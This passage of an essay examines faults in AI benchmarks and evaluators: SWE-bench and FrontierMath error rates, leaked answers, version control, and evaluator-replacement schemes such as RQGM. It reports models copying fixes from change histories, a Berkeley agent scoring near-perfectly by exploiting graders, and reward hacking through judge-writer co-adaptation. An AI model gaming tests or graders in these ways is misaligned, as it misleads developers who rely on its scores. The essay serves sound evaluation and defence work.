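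Both percentages treat the 445 unflagged tasks as sound, although nobody reviewed them in depth. If 5% of those are broken too, the engineers' figure rises to about 37%. The engineers listed tests that check too little of the requested feature as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Such tests matter most for proxy gaming because they let incomplete fixes pass, while overly strict tests make a score too low.

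Others had already found problems with the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of all the tasks that found 15% to 24% unsolvable. Its author told the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. OpenAI has now withdrawn its recommendation and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

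### Epoch AI's audit of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, originally estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* explains that the organisation collected errors as it found them and planned periodic updates. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It held back new scores until people had checked the problems thoroughly.

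The corrected version of FrontierMath came out in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. The 42% is a share of the whole set, unlike OpenAI's figure for SWE-bench Verified, but any errors the reviewers missed are still there.

An earlier check greatly underestimated the error rate. Epoch AI gave a random subsample a second expert review, which found errors in only about 5% of the problems. If 42% of that subsample was faulty, the reviewers caught only about 12% of the faulty problems, though the two checks may have counted different things as errors.

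Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the faults as "small but critical errors" and reports that scores are higher across the board on the new version, while the models' ranking is similar. The old version was therefore still useful for choosing between models, but much less useful for deciding whether AI had reached a particular level of mathematical ability.

The best model scored 88% on the hardest tier of the new version, which leaves little room to measure further progress. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a harder test of 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. Systems must prove or disprove each one in Lean, so grading doesn't rely on an answer key that could contain errors. Epoch warns that the formal statements may themselves contain errors, in which case a system could give a valid proof of something other than the intended problem.

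### Exploits and checks before release

Reviewing problems one at a time can miss weaknesses in the software that runs and scores them. To look for these weaknesses, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent solely to exploit the scoring. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent got perfect or nearly perfect scores on most of the eight benchmarks without solving any tasks. This shows that those benchmarks could be exploited, but not how often ordinary agents had exploited them.

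Developers can catch some faults before they use an item. In *Veritas*, Zhang and colleagues put official benchmark verifiers through up to five checks before trusting their verdicts:

1. The verifier accepts the reference solution.
2. It accepts some of the stored attempts and rejects others.
3. If someone deletes one of its checks, at least one stored attempt gets a different verdict.
4. A person examines every attempt whose verdict isn't the expected one.
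5. Three repeated runs give the same verdicts.

The third check can expose tests that contribute nothing, but all five checks depend on which attempts the developer has stored. For SWE-bench Verified, Zhang and colleagues used the original fix, an empty patch and the original fix with one line missing. None of these would reveal that a test rejects a correct patch because of a function's name. To find that out, the developer needs at least one correct solution by someone who hasn't seen the original fix.

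### A maintenance procedure

For a test suite that guides the repair agent, a developer could combine these precautions as follows:

1. Write down what a fix must achieve, separately from the tests, and link each test to the requirement it checks.
2. On a regular schedule, audit a random sample of items, looking at both passes and failures.
3. Hold an extra audit if scores stall or jump, if an agent passes an item that seemed impossible, or if the task or the set of levers changes.
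4. Add fresh items that have passed the checks above, and retire items whose answers have leaked.
5. Give the test a new version number whenever an item, the scoring code or the pass mark changes, and always report it with the score.
6. Keep old versions of the test and of the agents tuned on them.
7. Score earlier agents on the new version before comparing them with later ones.

A reviewer can recognise a faulty test by checking it against the separate document in the first step. The test for `get_annotation` matches no requirement in that document, so either the test is too strict or the document is missing a requirement.

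The work needed for re-scoring depends on what changed. If only the tests changed, the developer can run the new ones on saved patches. If the bug description changed, the old agent has to attempt the fix again, which requires its saved weights and harness.

Rollback also has to include the agent. Suppose a new version of the test has a faulty grader, and the developer notices the fault after the loop has made 40 changes to the harness and weights. Restoring the old grader won't undo changes that the loop accepted because of the fault. The developer should return to the agent saved before the new version, or retest the changes made since then.

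### Comparing scores across versions

When an old agent is no longer available, for instance because its provider has withdrawn the model, anchor items (items that appear in both versions) make it possible to compare scores.

Suppose each version has 1,000 items, of which 400 are anchors. Agent A solves 60% of version 1, including 60% of the anchors. Agent B later solves 70% of the anchors and 65% of the 600 new items in version 2, or 67% overall. B appears to be 7 points better, but on the anchors, which both agents attempted, it is 10 points better. The new items were 5 points harder for B than the anchors, which hid part of its improvement. With 400 anchors, the standard error of the comparison is about 3 points. With 40, it would be about 11.

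Now suppose B is no better than A, but the answers to the anchors leaked into B's training data. Without the leak, B would have solved 60% of the anchors, but remembered answers raise this to 85%. B solves 55% of the new items. The table also shows how A would do on version 2 if the developer could still run A.

| Agent | Anchors | New items | Version 2 score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 60% | 55% | 57% |
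| B, no leak | 70% | 65% | 67% |
| B, leaked anchors | 85% | 55% | 67% |

B's overall score is the same with and without the leak. But with the leak, B scores 25 points higher than A on the anchors, and the new items look 30 points harder than the old ones. A developer who uses this 30-point difference to convert later scores will overrate other agents too. An agent that has never seen the leaked answers and solves 55% of the new items would get a converted score of 85%. Rerunning A would expose the leak, because A scores only 5 points lower on the new items than on the old ones.

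In FrontierMath, 203 problems carried over unchanged and could serve as anchors, though they may not be typical of the old set because they are the ones without known errors. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to many of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI can check whether this access affects scores by comparing results on those problems with results on problems it holds out. Its report *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* says that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the accessible problems and 42% of the held-out ones in the three easier tiers. In the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the accessible problems and 55% of the held-out ones. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant, so there was no clear sign of a leak, but with so few problems a modest effect could go undetected.

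### Replacing the evaluator at checkpoints

Releasing new versions of the evaluator occasionally may be too slow for a loop that improves an agent continuously. If the evaluator stays fixed, scores remain comparable, but the loop can exploit the evaluator's errors for the whole run. Changing the evaluator along with the agent can correct those errors, but scores may then rise only because the evaluator has become more lenient.

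Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, a group led from the University of Cambridge, proposed a compromise in June 2026. They call it the Red Queen Gödel Machine, or RQGM, after the biological hypothesis that species must keep evolving to keep up with one another. It works like this:

1. The system freezes its current evaluators.
2. Agents edit their own code to produce variants, and the frozen evaluators score them.
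3. At a checkpoint, the system compares each evaluator with challengers that the search has produced. It tests them all on a fixed, held-out set of real examples with known answers.
4. A challenger replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on a cautious estimate of its accuracy, which allows for luck.
5. After a replacement, the system deletes every score the old evaluator gave and re-evaluates some of the earlier agents.

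Without the fifth step, the search would keep ranking agents by the old standard. When the researchers kept the old scores in a control experiment, a new evaluator hardly changed the ranking.

Checkpoints become rarer during the run to limit the work this step adds. Suppose replacing the evaluator meant repeating every evaluation so far. In a run of 1,000 evaluations, replacing it after each one would add about 500,000 repeats. Replacing it only after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 evaluations would add 1,023.

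On programming tasks, RQGM added a language-model reviewer to the usual tests. It had a higher pass rate on held-out tasks than the best previous method, which used 1.35 to 1.72 times as many tokens in its search. This result is the most convincing because ordinary tests measured the outcome.

RQGM also evolved agents that write research papers. A panel of four language-model reviewers accepted 38.8% of their papers on average, compared with 21.8% for a fixed-evaluator method with a similar search budget. One of the four came from RQGM itself, but the other three also accepted more of the RQGM agents' papers (42.0% against 25.7%). It is less certain that the papers were better. The reviewers accepted 2%, 43%, 81% and 29% of the same agent's papers, so they can't all be applying a sensible standard. Iacob and colleagues also found that such reviewers could accept AI-written papers up to 1.91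 times as readily as human ones. To reduce this bias, they rewarded RQGM's own reviewer during training for catching AI-written papers that its predecessor had accepted.

On mathematical proofs, the best evolved agent scored higher on average than a human-designed system (4.33 against 4.07 out of 7) but earned full marks less often (48.3% against 55.0%).

Iacob and colleagues describe these as early results from short runs and acknowledge that the fixed examples limit what a new evaluator can learn to measure. RQGM therefore still depends on a fixed criterion, but uses it to choose evaluators instead of agents. If the examples contain a consistent error, the system will tend to select evaluators that share it. Each checkpoint also reuses the same examples.

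### When the system and its evaluator adapt to each other

The survey by Wang and colleagues lists mutual adaptation as one of three causes of reward hacking. They suggest that models and evaluators that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. "Often" is part of their hypothesis rather than a measured rate, but a small experiment shows how this could happen.

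Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, trained one small neural network to write sequences of four symbols and another to judge them. Only 4,096 sequences are possible, and each has a known true quality, so Sarr could calculate the true results exactly. In the basic version, the judge also kept learning from the writer's output. True quality rose sharply at first and then almost stopped improving, while the judge's scores kept rising. Meanwhile, the writer's output narrowed to a few sequences, and the judge's ranking of all sequences became less accurate.

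The table gives average results at the end of training. Agreement is the rank correlation between the judge's scores and true quality.

| How the judge changed | True quality | Agreement |
|---|---:|---:|
| After every writer update | 1.594 | 0.449 |
| Never | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| After every tenth writer update | 1.912 | 0.674 |
| After every tenth, with corrections from known answers | 1.977 | 0.715 |
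| With continual access to true quality | 2.214 | 0.993 |

The frozen judge stayed more accurate, but the writer did hardly any better with it. Slower updates helped more, perhaps because they gave the writer time to explore before the judge changed. Averaging several judges raised true quality to 1.747, mainly by preventing one unusually bad run. For most methods, Sarr reports the best of the few settings tried, so the reported gains may be somewhat overstated. The experiment is also too small to establish the right schedule for a language model.

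RQGM also changes its evaluators slowly and checks them against known answers. But Sarr's judge learned directly from the writer's output, while RQGM selects evaluators by their accuracy on separate examples. RQGM's evaluators should therefore be less likely to start accepting the agent's mistakes, at least those the examples can reveal.

In *Maestro Order*, Aksu (2026) proposes monitoring continuously for such drift. The system uses cases where the truth later becomes known to estimate how often each verifier accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. If the two rates move closer together, the system gives that verifier less weight and brings in new verifiers. Aksu has tested the overall design only in simulation.

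The proposal relies too heavily on running tests. Aksu argues that the false-acceptance rate of such checks doesn't rise under optimisation, because the specification limits it. This would be true if the tests covered the whole specification, but the suite in the earlier example accepted 5% of wrong patches before tuning and 60% afterwards, and OpenAI's engineers found many real suites with similar gaps.

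### Who may change the criterion

An optimiser that could change the criterion could raise its score by lowering the standard. People who benefit from a higher score have a similar incentive, so they shouldn't be able to approve a change alone. If a test measures a dangerous capability, a company may instead prefer a low score, because a high one could delay a release. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* acknowledged that evaluations can both underestimate and overestimate performance in important risk categories.

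FrontierMath shows how hard independence can be. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about the arrangement. Epoch promised to disclose such details better in future, and it now states how much access OpenAI has when it publishes results. This lets other people take the conflict of interest into account when they judge the results, though it doesn't remove the conflict.

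The evidence required for a change should depend on the type of change. Correcting a test without changing the requirement should require only a correct solution that the test rejects or a wrong one that it accepts. Reviewers should decide whether the test is wrong before they learn which agents would benefit from the correction. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers first formed a judgement from the problem, the tests and the reference solution, then used the models' attempts as supporting evidence.

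Reviewers also need to look for both wrong passes and wrong failures. Suppose a test suite wrongly passes 5% of all patches and wrongly fails another 5%, so that an agent that gets 60% of its patches right also scores 60%. If the developer checks only the failures and corrects the wrong ones, the score rises to 65%, which is less accurate even though each correction is justified.

Test results can't determine whether to change the requirement itself, for example to allow or forbid a repair agent to copy a published fix. That depends on what people want, so the people who will rely on the work should decide. Scores under the new requirement should start a new series.

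### Auditing the auditor

A developer can estimate how reliable an auditor is without repeating the whole audit, which would itself need auditing, by planting known faults. If a reviewer catches 24 of 30 planted faults, the detection rate is about 80%. If the same reviewer raises no false alarms and finds faults in 8% of the real items, the true share of faulty items is probably closer to 10%.

Another way to estimate the number of faults is to compare two reviewers who work separately. Suppose one finds 40 faults and the other finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the faults on the first list, so they probably found about half of all the faults. That suggests a total of 60, of which the two reviewers have found 50. This assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If they tend to miss the same faults, the true total is higher.

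Neither method can detect kinds of fault that nobody thinks to plant and every reviewer overlooks. To find those, the developer needs information from outside the evaluation, such as users' bug reports, failures after release and outside audits. Publishing some of the items and the reasons for each change makes outside audits easier, but published items can't stay in a hidden test. The developer can stop adding layers of review when the errors likely to remain are too small to change the decision that depends on the score.
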